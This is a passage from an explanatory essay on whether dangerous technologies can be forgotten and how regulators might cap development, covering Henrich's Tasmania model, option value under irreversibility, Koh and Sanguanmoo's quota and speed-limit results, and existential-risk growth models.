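In his model, $N$ learners all try to copy the most skilled person of the previous generation, the best maker of fishing nets, for example. Most do worse than their teacher. A few do better, through luck or a successful experiment, and the best of them becomes the teacher of the next generation. A large group is more likely to include someone who matches or surpasses the old master. The average level of skill changes in each generation by

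$$\Delta \bar{z} = -\alpha + \beta(\varepsilon + \ln N)$$

Here $\alpha$ measures how far copies typically fall short of the original, $\beta$ measures how much the copies vary, and $\varepsilon$ is a mathematical constant of about 0.577. Variation helps, because the next generation copies only the best result. Skill improves if

$$N > \exp(\alpha/\beta - \varepsilon)$$

and declines if there are fewer learners than this. The ratio $\alpha/\beta$ therefore measures how hard the skill is to keep. At a ratio of 6, a society needs about 227 learners, and at a ratio of 8, about 1,670. Each additional point multiplies the requirement by about 2.7. A society with 800 learners would go on improving at the easier skill while gradually losing the harder one.

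Henrich estimates that Tasmania had roughly 800 learners, based on an estimated population of 4,000 when Europeans arrived. People had walked there from mainland Australia about 34,000 years ago, and they could learn from people across southern Australia until rising seas cut them off between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. By Henrich's count, Tasmanians had only about 24 kinds of tool by the time of European contact, while mainland Aboriginal people had nearly all of these and hundreds more.

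Some of this difference may reflect things that Tasmanians never had. Bone tools provide the clearest evidence of loss. At one site, there was one bone tool for every three stone tools 7,000 years ago, but only one for every fifteen by 4,000 years ago. Bone tools disappeared altogether about 3,500 years ago. Fish bones also disappear from the record by about 3,800 years ago, although Henrich acknowledges a suggestion that the earlier ones came from the stomachs of butchered seals. Meanwhile, stone tools became somewhat finer. Henrich's model allows for this combination, since a smaller population can still improve at simple skills.

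In the model by Aiyar and colleagues, rediscovering a technique restores it if there are enough customers. In Henrich's model, a clever person may reinvent a difficult skill many times, but it deteriorates each time because there are too few learners to maintain it. Bostrom's argument that physicists would rediscover a forgotten weapon therefore holds only if there are enough physicists to maintain the knowledge. That would be easy with a one-sentence recipe like his but harder with a delicate craft.

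### What the Tasmanians lost

Critics have attacked both the Tasmanian evidence and the model. In *Tasmanian Knowledge and Skill*, the anthropologist Read argues that the Tasmanians' tools were good enough for their needs. He thinks people more often drop skills because they change how they get food or adopt other technology. On this view, a shorter list of tools, like the disappearance of typewriters, is not evidence of forgetting.

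In his best argument against this, Henrich compares Tasmania with Tierra del Fuego, at the tip of South America. The Fuegians lived further south than the Tasmanians, in a similarly cold and windy climate, and also hunted seals and birds. But they had bows, nets, barbed spears and sewn bark canoes, and they kept in contact with larger populations to the north. If the Tasmanian climate made such tools unnecessary, it is hard to see why the Fuegians made them.

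Vaesen, Collard and colleagues raise a more damaging objection in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016). They maintain that bone points are the only artefact Tasmanians are known to have stopped making, and that these were easy to make, by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end against something rough. After giving up bone points, Tasmanians still made woven baskets, waterproof shelters and bark canoes, all of which were harder to make. Henrich's model predicts instead that the hardest skills disappear first.

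He can answer that the lost skill may have been tailoring, which is harder than sharpening a bone, since people probably used some of the bone tools to make warm clothing. But clothing seldom survives for archaeologists to find. The two sides also disagree about the canoes, which Vaesen and colleagues call seaworthy and Henrich calls crude rafts. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues replied to the critique in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, but they left Tasmania for a separate paper and said that little in the theory depended on it.

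In their argument about the model, Vaesen and colleagues cite field studies in which children in small societies learn mainly from their parents. Simulations show no link between population size and skill if everyone learns only from a parent or copies whatever is most common. Vaesen and colleagues add that people who notice their skills slipping can practise more, or can keep fishing with nets and accept a smaller catch.

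Henrich's original paper already included learning from parents. If a share $p$ of learning is from the most skilled person and the rest is from parents, the equation becomes

$$\Delta \bar{z} = p[-\alpha + \beta(\varepsilon + \ln N)]$$

Change is slower, but the minimum number of learners is the same unless $p$ is zero. Henrich and colleagues cite evidence that young people in small societies later learn from especially successful hunters and healers. This is a good reply to the claim that the model needs everyone to copy the best person. However, the equation also implies that children who copy their parents lose no skill on average, which is generous for a theory about imperfect copying.

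Another condition is that Tasmanian bands learned from one another, since otherwise losing contact with the mainland would have made little difference. In his earlier reply to Read, *Understanding Cultural Evolutionary Models* (2006), Henrich points out that hunting with dogs spread quickly across Tasmania after Europeans brought them, and that stone from one quarry turns up along the western and northern coasts. In his second reply, *The Misuse of a Mathematical Model*, Read accepts the mathematics but still rejects one of the assumptions needed to apply it to hunter-gatherers.

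Comparisons between societies give mixed results on whether larger populations have more complex technology. Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that tested population size alongside at least one rival explanation, such as environmental risk, and only two of them found this link. The evidence is better for farmers and herders. In *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, Collard, Ruttle and colleagues (2013) compared 40 such groups and found that larger groups had more kinds of tools and more complex tools.

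Henrich and colleagues respond that many of the negative studies counted too few people. The theory is about everyone who shares information, and a census of one hunter-gatherer group leaves out the neighbouring groups its members learn from. The objection is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because unmeasured contact could explain away almost any negative result.

Laboratory experiments have not resolved the disagreement. Henrich and colleagues cite several in which larger or better-connected groups accumulated more skill. In *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (2019), however, volunteers' paper planes improved over successive generations when each volunteer could learn from one earlier participant, but not when each could learn from two or four. Too many examples may have overloaded their memory. A difficult skill is plausibly harder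 to keep when few people are learning it, but Tasmania is poor evidence that this has happened.

### Masters and apprentices

Both models assume that some teaching takes place, without explaining why a skilled person would teach. In *Clans, Guilds, and Markets*, de la Croix, Doepke and Mokyr (2017) study this question for the centuries before industrialisation, when craftsmen learned almost everything as apprentices. No contract could specify exactly what a master would teach and how well, and an apprentice could not judge the teaching until it was over, so a master who had already received his fee had a reason to teach badly.

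The solution depended on who could enforce the bargain. In the simplest version of the model by de la Croix and colleagues, nobody can enforce it, so children learn only from their own parents. In a clan, trust and reputation let them learn from uncles and other relatives as well. Guilds enforced training between unrelated people, and later courts and other authorities did so in an open market. Each step lets apprentices learn from a wider range of masters and adopt the best method they see. In the model, this is why Western Europe moved ahead of regions where people learned within clans.

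Their theory explains how fast skills spread, but the same institutions should also affect whether societies lose them. In the model by Aiyar and colleagues, each practitioner teaches a technique to only one successor, so one idle generation is enough to end it. If journeymen carry a technique to workshops in several towns, it disappears only if every town abandons it.

The modelling paper *Cultural specialization as a double-edged sword* (2023) suggests that dividing a population into specialised guilds can increase the number of things it knows how to do, but also make losses more likely. Even in a country of 50 million people, there may be only 30 who know how to do a particular job, and the survival of that skill depends on those 30.

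### Forgetting in a literate society

Aiyar and colleagues apply their argument mainly to societies in which people had to keep technical knowledge in their heads. Today a generation can pass on a design in writing without using it, so their model's crucial assumption no longer holds for explicit knowledge.

Printing did much less for tacit knowledge. de la Croix and colleagues note that even after Gutenberg, printed material played a limited part in training craftsmen, and that until the middle of the 19th century there were few ways to learn a trade except from someone who practised it. Aiyar and colleagues think their mechanism is "arguably still of some relevance in modern times", because workers pass on skills to younger colleagues on the job. This can stop if an industry shrinks or moves abroad. MacKenzie and Spinardi make a similar argument about nuclear weapons designers.

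Even where the mechanism still works, halting development would not trigger it. In the model by Aiyar and colleagues, a halt means setting $\gamma$ to zero, and people then continue to use and teach everything they already know, forgetting only what they stop using. A regulator who wants dangerous know-how to fade would therefore also have to end its use, and keep it out of use until the people who had practised it could no longer teach. That takes one generation in the model, which has no shorter period. The model therefore cannot be used to predict the effects of a break of five or ten years, for which modern firms provide better evidence.

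The ban would also have to cover almost everyone, or people could relearn the technique from abroad, as Europeans did with medicine. Use of related techniques would have to fall too, or they would lead people back to the lost one, as with Bostrom's elastic bands. *Use it or lose it* (2025) models how Neanderthals might have made campfires from wildfires, a skill that would be hard to recover from nothing. Its central assumption is that nobody could reinvent the whole procedure alone, because it involved finding a suitable ember, carrying it home, drying and storing wood, and arranging the fire so that air could circulate.

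If a modern society did lose a technique in this way, it would probably recover it much faster than medieval builders recovered cement. The long delays in the model come from a very low rate of discovery, and modern societies employ large numbers of researchers. Those researchers would usually also have a finished example to examine, as Brunelleschi did, and documents, which he lacked.

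## The case for capping development in advance

A modern society would probably recover a lost technique fairly quickly, so a regulator who mistakenly allows a dangerous one cannot count on it being forgotten. That is a reason to limit development before anyone makes a dangerous discovery. But nobody knows at that stage whether the discovery will be dangerous, so the limit may hold back something valuable. Economists worked out how to weigh these considerations in the 1970s, in work on wilderness.

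### What it is worth to wait

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied whether to develop a natural area that nobody could restore afterwards. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, studied whether to destroy public forest for a ring road around Paris. A planner who replaces an uncertain future with its average will make irreversible choices too often, even if he does not mind risk. He can preserve the forest now and still build the road later, but he cannot get the forest back once the road is built. Option value is the value of keeping this choice open until more is known.

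The same reasoning applies to a technology. Suppose a technology has an 80 percent chance of being safe, and that each period of use brings society a benefit of 10 if it is safe and a loss of 30 if it is harmful. Using it for one period is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2 on average. There are two periods, which count equally. Society learns between them whether the technology is safe, except where the table notes otherwise.

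| Choice | Period 1 | Period 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Develop now, with no way back | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Develop now, and drop it if harmful | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Wait, and free news arrives | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Wait, and no news arrives | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Run a one-tenth-scale trial now, with no way back | 0.2 | 7.4 | 7.6 |

Developing now is better than never developing, but waiting for free news about whether the technology is harmful is worth twice as much. By waiting, society gives up an expected gain of 2 in the first period and avoids an expected loss of 6 in the second. If society could drop a harmful technology after one period, it would avoid the second-period loss anyway, so it would do better to develop at once.

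Graham-Tomasi (1985), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Irreversible Investments*, restates Arrow and Fisher's rule as a "shadow tax" on development. A planner who expects to learn should develop now only if

$$V_1 > \alpha(1-\Pi)(P_h - D_2)$$

where $V_1$ is the first-period gain from developing, $\alpha$ is the weight on the second period, $1-\Pi$ is the chance that development turns out to be a mistake, and $P_h - D_2$ is what the mistake costs in the second period. In the example, the gain is 2 and the shadow tax is 0.2 × 30 = 6, so society should wait.

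Under this rule, if no news is coming, society should develop a technology whenever the chance that it is safe is above 75 percent. If free news is coming and development cannot be reversed, the threshold rises to about 86 percent, above which society should still develop without waiting. The prospect of learning therefore changes the decision only when the chance of safety is between these two figures.

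Economists use "option value" for two different quantities, which Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, separates. The quasi-option value is what news is worth to someone who has already decided to wait, here 8 − 2 = 6. The other measure, from the theory of business investment, is what society gains from being able to postpone the decision. Here that is 8 − 4 = 4, because developing now was the best choice available without postponement. In Traeger's notation, society should develop now only if

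$$NPV > QOV + SOV$$

The left side, 4, is the value of developing now compared with never developing. The right side is the quasi-option value of 6 plus a "simple option value" of 2, the value of being able to develop later even without news.

Waiting can be the worse choice even when the quasi-option value is positive, because the net benefit of preservation can be negative although the quasi-option value cannot. For example, if society can drop a harmful technology, news is still worth 6 to someone who waits, but waiting is worth 8 in total and developing now is worth 10. *Quasi-option value* (1987) attributes a dispute in the earlier literature to the mistake of treating a positive quasi-option value as proof that waiting is best.

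The original results covered all-or-nothing choices and benefits that rise in proportion to development. Graham-Tomasi shows that society should also develop less at first when it can choose any amount of development and each additional unit brings less benefit than the last. Some later economists thought the result often fails under more general conditions. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002) reply in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* that the true exceptions are rather special and probably unimportant in practice.

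A more practical limitation is that news may never come. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter on cost-benefit analysis, points out that delay gains nothing if it cannot resolve the ignorance. If the chance of news is *n*, waiting is worth 2 + 6*n*, which exceeds 4 only if *n* is greater than 1/3.

If news comes only from using the technology, waiting without a trial is worth 2, and a small trial is much better. A one-tenth-scale trial yields an expected 0.2 in the first period. In the second, society expands the technology to full scale if it is safe. If it is harmful, society is stuck with the one-tenth already in use, which reduces the expected value by 0.6. The total is 7.6, nearly as much as when news arrives without use.

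By the same arithmetic, a trial at scale $s$ is worth 8 − 4*s*, so the smallest possible trial would be best if it revealed as much as a large one, which is implausible. Suppose that the one-tenth trial reveals the truth with probability $q$, and that society expands the technology if it learns nothing. The trial is then worth 2.2 + 5.4*q*, and it beats immediate full development only if $q$ is above one in three. Some harms might not appear in a small trial at all, such as a crash that a financial product causes only once millions of people hold it.

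### A developer who knows more than the regulator

The argument so far assumes that society learns and decides as one person. In practice, the people who learn first usually work for the firm that builds the technology, and the firm may want to go further than society does. This is the central problem of Koh and Sanguanmoo's 2024 paper. They write that a firm might want to go too far because it bears only part of the harm, captures an unusually large share of the gains, or worries less about risk.

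In the model, a technology is either safe or harmful, and the regulator and developer start with the same estimate $\mu_0$ of the probability that it is safe. The developer raises the level of development, $l$, learns privately about the technology's safety while doing so, and chooses when to stop. $U(\mu, l)$ is the developer's expected payoff from stopping at level $l$ with estimate $\mu$, and $V(\mu, l)$ is society's expected payoff. At any given estimate, the developer's ideal level is at least as high as society's.

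The regulator can tax or subsidise each level but does not know what the developer has learned or how the developer learns, whether quickly, slowly or not at all. So it looks for the policy with the best worst-case result over every possible way of learning, counting tax revenue as part of that result.

The solution is a fixed fee for taking part and a hard quota, with no further tax below the quota. The quota $L^*$ is the level that maximises

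$$[U(\mu_0,l)-U(\mu_0,0)] + V(\mu_0,l)$$

and the fee is

$$\lambda^* = U(\mu_0,L^*)-U(\mu_0,0)$$

Suppose that the developer and society each gain 10 per unit of development if the technology is safe and each lose 30 per unit if it is harmful. At development level $l$, a harmful technology also causes society a further loss of $5l^2$, which the developer ignores. If the chance of safety is 80 percent, the developer expects $2l$ and society expects $2l - l^2$. Their sum, $4l - l^2$, is greatest at level 2, so the quota is 2 and the fee is 4. If the developer learns nothing, it develops up to the quota, and society can expect 0 from the technology and 4 from the fee.

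Society can also expect at least this 4, however the developer learns. The developer is just willing to pay the fee if it expects to learn nothing, and since it could always ignore news, the prospect of learning only makes taking part more attractive. Below the quota, the tax gives the developer no reason to stop. If it stops anyway, it must have become so pessimistic that even it, the keener party, no longer wants to continue, so society also prefers to stop. Otherwise, the quota stops it at level 2. Every way of learning is therefore at least as good for society as no learning. No other policy can guarantee more, because the developer might learn nothing, in which case no policy can achieve more than 4.

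A tax on each unit of development, with no quota, can lead to large losses for society. With a tax of 4 per unit, the developer goes ahead only if it thinks the technology is more than 85 percent likely to be safe, so at first it does not start. But suppose an early test either reveals that the technology is harmful or, about 93 percent of the time, raises the developer's estimate to 86 percent. After the second result, the developer makes a small profit on every further unit, so it develops to the highest possible level, say 100. Society then expects to gain 440 from the technology and 400 in tax but to lose 7,000 from the additional harm, a net loss of 6,160. Under the quota, the same test result would leave society with a gain of 6 from the technology plus the fee.

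With a higher tax, development would require more optimism, so the remaining chance of harm would be smaller. But any tax low enough to allow development leaves some chance of harm, and if the technology can grow far enough, the loss eventually exceeds the tax revenue.

Koh and Sanguanmoo show that, for a wide class of policies, the worst way of learning is one where the only possible news is bad and might arrive at any moment. As long as none arrives, the developer becomes slightly more optimistic, just enough to continue. They think this pattern is natural for technologies whose harms are rare and extreme, such as an engineered pandemic or a market crash, because each stretch without a disaster makes the technology look safer.

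A developer's caution does not necessarily solve the problem. In one of the paper's examples with no tax, the developer and society are both risk-averse, with coefficients $\gamma_A$ and $\gamma_P$ respectively. The chance that the developer reaches level $l$ with a harmful technology falls in proportion to $e^{-2\gamma_A l}$, while society's loss grows in proportion to $e^{\gamma_P l}$. If society is more than twice as risk-averse as the developer, the loss grows faster than the chance shrinks, and the expected damage has no limit.

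A tax that rises steeply enough with each further unit also makes the developer eventually stop, so the regulator does not strictly need a ban at the quota. The hard quota is the extreme case of such a tax. Koh and Sanguanmoo see their result as related in spirit to Weitzman's classic 1974 comparison of taxes and quantity limits. They also cite his growth model for irreversibility.

Making the developer pay for harm afterwards helps only up to a point, because a firm can lose no more than it has. In the example, a firm that can pay at most 20 bears the full additional harm up to level 2. To bear it up to level 20, the firm would have to be able to pay 2,000.

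Koh and Sanguanmoo compare their policy to a regulatory sandbox, in which firms test new products under relaxed rules. By 2020, regulators in more than 50 jurisdictions had some form of sandbox for financial technology. The comparison fits the tax-free range better than the quota. Firms enter a real sandbox to get temporary relief from rules that apply outside it, whereas in the model nobody may go beyond the boundary.

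Koh and Sanguanmoo also concede that the quota may seem too strict. A developer that becomes almost certain of safety must stop at the same level as one barely willing to continue, even though society would want the first to go on. The regulator cannot tell the two apart, since both would ask for permission. But if the regulator can learn for itself, it can adjust the quota as its estimate changes, and they prove that such an adaptive quota is again the best worst-case policy. The regulator's own expertise is therefore valuable, because the quota stays fixed without it.

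### Speed limits

In the main version of the 2024 model, learning comes only from development, and time plays no role. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) adds learning by waiting, which other economists, such as Acemoglu and Lensman, had studied separately. The two kinds of learning can depend on each other. For example, a side effect may become visible only after people have used a technology widely and enough time has passed.

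The developer now chooses a level $\ell_t$ in each period, and the level can never fall. Society's payoff in each period depends on the current level, so a harmful technology keeps causing harm. The developer's payoff is a convex function $g$ of society's, so the developer is less sensitive to losses than society is, or more sensitive to gains. Unlike in the earlier paper, the regulator does not count tax revenue as a benefit.

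Suppose the developer in the two-period example bears only half the harm, so it loses 15 per period where society loses 30. Developing at once is then worth 10 to the developer, and waiting for free news is worth 8. The developer will go ahead, although for society waiting is worth 8 and developing at once only 4.

To set the limit, the regulator first asks what it would do if it controlled the technology directly and had only its own information. It solves

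$$\max_{\ell_1\le\ell_2\le\dots\le\ell_T}\; E\big[V(\mu_1,\ell_1)+\beta V(\mu_2,\ell_2)+\dots+\beta^{T-1}V(\mu_T,\ell_T)\big]$$

where $\beta$ is the weight on each period relative to the one before, and $\mu_t$ is the estimate of safety in period $t$, once the technology has reached level $\ell_t$. The solution is a path $\bar\ell_1, \bar\ell_2, \dots$ that depends on what the regulator learns along the way. An adaptive speed limit turns this path into a cap:

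$$\phi_t=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } \ell_t\le\bar\ell_t\\ +\infty & \text{if } \ell_t>\bar\ell_t\end{cases}$$

Here $\phi_t$ is the penalty in period $t$. The developer may go slower than the cap but not faster. In the example with free news, the cap is zero in the first period and rises to full scale in the second if the news is good. If news comes only from use and the smallest informative trial is one-tenth scale, the first cap is one-tenth.

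According to the paper's first theorem, this policy gives the best worst-case result whatever the developer learns privately and whichever of these preferences it has. As in the earlier paper, no policy can guarantee more than direct control, because the developer might know nothing that the regulator does not. The harder part is to show that a developer who goes slower than the cap never makes society worse off. For this, Koh and Sanguanmoo prove an inequality of the form

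$$\Delta V \;\ge\; \frac{1}{g'(0)}\,\Delta U$$

where $\Delta V$ is society's expected gain from a lower level compared with a higher one, $\Delta U$ is the developer's, and $g'(0)$, the slope of $g$ just above zero, is positive. If the developer gains by holding back, society gains too.

For example, suppose the regulator thinks the technology is 90 percent likely to be safe and allows full development now. The developer has private results that lower its estimate to 60 percent, and it expects a decisive test before the second period. Developing now is worth 0 to the developer and waiting is worth 6, so it waits. For society, given the same information, developing now is worth −12 and waiting is worth 6. Waiting rather than developing now therefore gains the developer 6 and society 18.

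The second theorem concerns whether the regulator will keep to its policy. Koh and Sanguanmoo call a policy time-consistent if, whenever the regulator reconsiders, it can find no other policy that is at least as good in every case and better in some. They describe three ways a policy can fail this test. The developer may act strategically to influence future rules, as buyers postpone a purchase when they expect a price cut. The regulator may rule out some possibilities that had justified the original policy. Or the regulator may lose its reason to follow through once the technology has reached a higher level.

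If the number of possible technology levels is finite, the adaptive speed limit is the only robust policy that passes. Other robust policies have the same cap but may pay the developer to reach it. The payment does no harm in the worst case, where the developer has no private doubts. But a bonus of 7 for developing at once would persuade the doubtful developer above to give up its gain of 6 from waiting, and society would lose 18. A regulator who reconsiders would therefore cancel the bonus, leaving only the cap.

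The theorem assumes that the regulator's aims stay the same, so it does not cover a new government that cares less about the harm, or an agency whose staff hope to work for the developer. The theorem removes one reason to break a promise, but political pressure to break it may remain.

Speed limits may also allow time to make a technology safer, in which case waiting is valuable even to a regulator who expects to learn nothing new. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave this possibility out of their main model to isolate learning, but they say their results still hold if a harmful technology can become safe over time, as long as making it safe is no easier at larger scale.

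### Which conclusions depend on irreversibility

Governments reversed the deployment of CFC-11 without anyone losing the knowledge of how to make it, but Koh and Sanguanmoo use one variable for both deployment and knowledge. In the 2024 paper, that variable may stand for the computation used to train an AI model, the frontier of synthetic biology, or the number of people who hold a new financial product. The 2026 paper likewise covers a technology that firms have "deployed or developed".

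The main result of the 2024 paper does not depend on irreversibility. Suppose the developer could return to a lower level of development after bad news. It would do so only if it preferred that level. Society wants no more development than the developer does, so it would also prefer the lower level to staying at the quota. The fee and quota therefore still guarantee the same minimum. Their purpose is to restrain a firm that wants too much development, which is a problem whether or not development can be reversed.

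Irreversibility matters more once the regulator itself learns. If the regulator could reverse development, it could let the developer go further, see what happened, and order a retreat if necessary, so an adaptive quota would start higher. Koh and Sanguanmoo argue for going slowly in the 2026 paper, writing that precaution can be worthwhile "precisely because the technology is irreversible."

The two-period example shows roughly how irreversible the technology has to be to justify a cap. Suppose a ban after bad news removes a share $r$ of the second-period harm, either because people forget the technology or because they stop using it. Developing now is then worth $4 + 6r$, which exceeds the value of waiting for free news only if $r$ is above two-thirds. If news comes only from use, the same threshold determines whether immediate full development is better than the one-tenth trial.

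With the odds in this example, modest forgetting would therefore not overturn the case for a cap. If know-how fades by 5 percent a year and the harm falls in proportion, removing two-thirds of the harm takes about 22 years, which is too slow to help a regulator worried about the next decade. A ban on use might remove as much almost at once, if the government can enforce it. So for technologies that need large factories or many customers, the case for an early cap depends less on whether people forget than on whether governments can control use.

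A model that uses a single variable for knowledge and deployment also cannot represent a policy of allowing research while capping deployment. This policy would be useless against Bostrom's imaginary bomb, because the discovery itself lets anyone cause a catastrophe. It might work well for a financial product, because knowing how to design one does no harm until somebody sells it. A regulator needs to know which case it faces before deciding what to cap.

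### What worst-case reasoning costs

A regulator that plans for the worst way the developer might learn gives up some value if the developer learns in any better way. In the quota example, suppose the developer would discover the truth immediately. Without a quota, it would abandon a harmful technology and take a safe one to level 100, which is worth an expected 800 to society. With the quota, society gets only 16. If the developer would learn nothing, society loses 9,800 without a quota and gets 0 with one. Leaving the fee aside, a regulator that thought these were the only two possibilities would have to be about 93 percent confident that the developer would learn immediately to prefer no quota.

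This figure depends heavily on the highest level the technology can reach. If that level is 10, the regulator needs to be only about 56 percent confident. Worst-case reasoning is therefore easiest to justify for technologies whose harm could grow enormously, and hard to justify for most others.

Koh and Sanguanmoo offer two defences. First, the policy that is best on average may be impossible to calculate, because each combination of tax and way of learning gives the developer a different problem, and few of these problems have known solutions. Second, they suggest, but do not prove, that simple quotas may perform well on average for reasonable beliefs about how firms learn. They instead show how badly some other policies can do.

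Their policy is also less robust than it sounds, because it takes the starting estimate of safety as given. In the example, the quota is 0 if the chance of safety is 75 percent, 2 if it is 80 percent, and 12 if it is 90 percent, so two regulators with different estimates could apply the same theorem and disagree about whether to allow any development. Regulators seldom know this chance to within 15 percentage points. Koh and Sanguanmoo note that, in one study of experts and forecasters, the 25th and 75th percentiles of estimated extreme risk from AI differed by a factor of about 100.

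### Who would set the cap

In the models, there is one developer, the regulator can observe the level of development, and the penalty is large enough that nobody ever exceeds the limit. The first assumption fails if several countries are developing the technology, and a national cap then slows only the firms within its reach. Whether a regulator can observe the level of development depends on the technology. It could in principle count the computation that goes into an AI model, but there is no obvious unit for the frontier of synthetic biology. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should decide, and how to monitor and enforce them. They describe these as questions for democratic deliberation.

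Koh and Sanguanmoo do not claim that AI needs a limit now. In 2023, a number of prominent people signed an open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments. They argued that developers should build powerful systems only when they have good reason to expect positive effects and manageable risks. Koh and Sanguanmoo write that, with hindsight, the call for a pause "seems premature", because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and continued scaling has taught people a great deal. They add that policy action may still be some way from being warranted.

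Hindsight is a poor test of a decision to wait. In the two-period example, waiting is right even though it looks unnecessary afterwards in the four cases out of five where the technology turns out to be safe. A lack of disasters so far is also the kind of evidence that leads developers to continue in the 2024 paper's worst case. It should make a regulator somewhat more optimistic, but how much depends on whether earlier systems could have revealed the danger. Their stronger argument is that scaling itself was informative. If so, a complete pause would have given up learning by doing, and slower scaling might have been better than either a pause or no limit.

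### Benefits that delay may lose for good

Delay can be irreversible too. If the technology in the example is safe, society loses 10 by waiting and can't recover it later. If the technology is a medical treatment, some people who needed it will die during the delay. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* warns that delay often gradually reduces total benefits and sometimes misses an important window of opportunity. In their 2024 paper, Koh and Sanguanmoo agree that holding up progress forever would be "a different kind of tragedy", and their speed limits are meant to rise when the news is good.

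But a cap may stay in place when it should be lifted. The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Regulatory real options* applies the theory of irreversible investment to regulation and observes that governments rarely remove rules. In the two-period example, let $x$ be the chance that the cap stays in place after good news. Waiting is then worth $8(1 - x)$, so if the cap is more likely than not to stay, society does better to develop at once. The same calculation applies if $x$ is the chance that delay misses the only opportunity to develop the technology. A regulator could reduce the first danger by giving the cap an expiry date, but this would also lift a cap that ought to stay.

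Frequent changes to a cap can delay useful investment. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* argues that some fluctuations in business investment arise because firms that cannot recover what they spend find it worthwhile to postpone projects when events are uncertain. A firm that does not know where next year's limit will be may likewise put off building a laboratory, even one whose research would have informed the regulator. This is a reason to announce in advance what evidence would lead the regulator to raise or lower the cap.

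Both the example and the 2026 model also set the payoff from not developing at zero, which assumes that waiting does no harm. That is probably close to the truth for a new financial product. But waiting does harm in every period if the technology is a vaccine against a disease that is already spreading, or a defence against a weapon that already exists. If that harm is more than 4 in the two-period example, society should develop the technology at once, even though it can never go back.

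## The case that a halt leaves existing danger in place

A halt also does harm if people already know how to make something dangerous. If that knowledge cannot be unlearned, the danger lasts as long as the halt does, and some economists conclude that a permanent halt is riskier than continuing.

### A hazard that never falls

If a halt leaves a constant hazard rate $h$, the chance of surviving for $t$ years is $e^{-ht}$, which approaches zero as $t$ grows. A society that continues development may face a higher hazard for a while, but if it reaches technology that makes it safe, its cumulative hazard stops growing.

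Suppose, using invented numbers, that a halt today leaves a hazard of 0.2 percent a year, while pressing on brings a hazard of 0.5 percent a year for 50 years and none after that. The total risk of pressing on is 50 × 0.005 = 0.25, so the chance of survival is $e^{-0.25}$, or about 78 percent, and stays there. The halt does better at first, with 82 percent survival over 100 years, but its total risk also reaches 0.25 after 125 years and keeps growing. Over 1,000 years, the chance of survival under the halt is 14 percent.

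Now suppose that the danger fades as people forget, at a forgetting rate $f$. The total risk of the halt up to year $t$ is then

$$\frac{h}{f}\left(1-e^{-ft}\right)$$

which never exceeds $h/f$. The halt is permanently safer than pressing on if 0.002/$f$ is less than 0.25, which means a forgetting rate above 0.8 percent a year. At exactly that rate, the hazard halves about every 87 years.

| Policy | Survival over 100 years | Over 1,000 years | For ever |
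|---|---|---|---|
| Press on | 78% | 78% | 78% |
| Halt, nothing forgotten | 82% | 14% | 0% |
| Halt, danger fades 0.5% a year | 85% | 67% | 67% |
| Halt, danger fades 2% a year | 92% | 90% | 90% |
| Halt, nine-tenths fades 5% a year, one-tenth never | 95% | 79% | 0% |

The last row is perhaps the most realistic, since explicit knowledge may survive after tacit knowledge is gone. If a tenth of the danger never fades, catastrophe is still certain eventually. But the halt remains safer for about 1,070 years, so even partial forgetting makes a large practical difference.

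### Spending less time in danger

The fullest statement of the case against stopping comes from the economists Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*. They study existential catastrophes, meaning human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of welfare. In their first model, the hazard depends only on the level of technology, $A$. It is always positive but may rise or fall as technology advances. Total risk is

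$$X=\int_0^\infty h(A_t)\,dt=\int_{A_0}^{\infty}\frac{h(A)}{\dot A}\,dA$$

and the chance of surviving for ever is $e^{-X}$. The first integral adds up the hazard over time, and the second adds it up over levels of technology. Each level contributes its hazard multiplied by the time society spends there, which is shorter when technology grows faster. In the illustration, if society could get through the dangerous 50 years of development in 25, its chance of survival would rise from 78 to 88 percent.

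In this model, society has to pass through every level whether or not it accelerates. If the hazard eventually falls fast enough for $X$ to be finite, acceleration improves the chance of survival. If it doesn't, catastrophe is certain even at the original speed, so acceleration can't make survival less likely. People living through such an acceleration might well think it was making things worse, because the hazard would rise sooner.

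A permanent halt fixes the hazard at a positive level, which makes it impossible to survive indefinitely. Going backwards would not help either. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its state in 1924, when the hazard may have been much lower. Like Bostrom, they assume that people would rediscover what they had lost, so humanity would probably go through the next century's nuclear standoffs and biological dangers again, and after enough repetitions one of them would end in catastrophe.

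This first model gives no reason to expect that technology will ever become safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner admit that if progress has so far made the world more dangerous, speeding it up on the basis of this model would rely on "blind hope".

### Why a richer society might be safer

Their second model supplies a reason, which is that richer people are willing to pay more for safety. Society can consume at most $A$, and a planner chooses what share $x$ of this it actually consumes. It gives up the rest for safety, for example by banning risky production methods or by paying for systems that detect pandemics. The hazard is

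$$h=\bar h A^{\alpha}x^{\beta}$$

where $\bar h$ sets the overall scale. A positive $\alpha$ means that better technology is more dangerous if $x$ stays the same. Because $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, society can always use new technology to reduce the hazard without consuming less than before.

At first, people are poor and each bit of consumption is worth a lot, so the planner gives up no consumption and the hazard rises. As people get richer, additional consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, so the planner gives up a growing share and the hazard falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this an "existential risk Kuznets curve", by analogy with the theory that pollution rises and then falls as countries develop. This can happen even if the planner doesn't care much about the distant future.

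Whether the hazard falls fast enough depends on $\gamma$, which measures how quickly additional consumption loses its value. If $\gamma$ is greater than 1, there is a limit to how well off consumption can make anyone, and the planner ends up putting almost everything new into safety. The hazard then eventually falls each year by the fraction

$$\frac{(\beta-\alpha)(\gamma-1)}{\beta+\gamma-1}\,g$$

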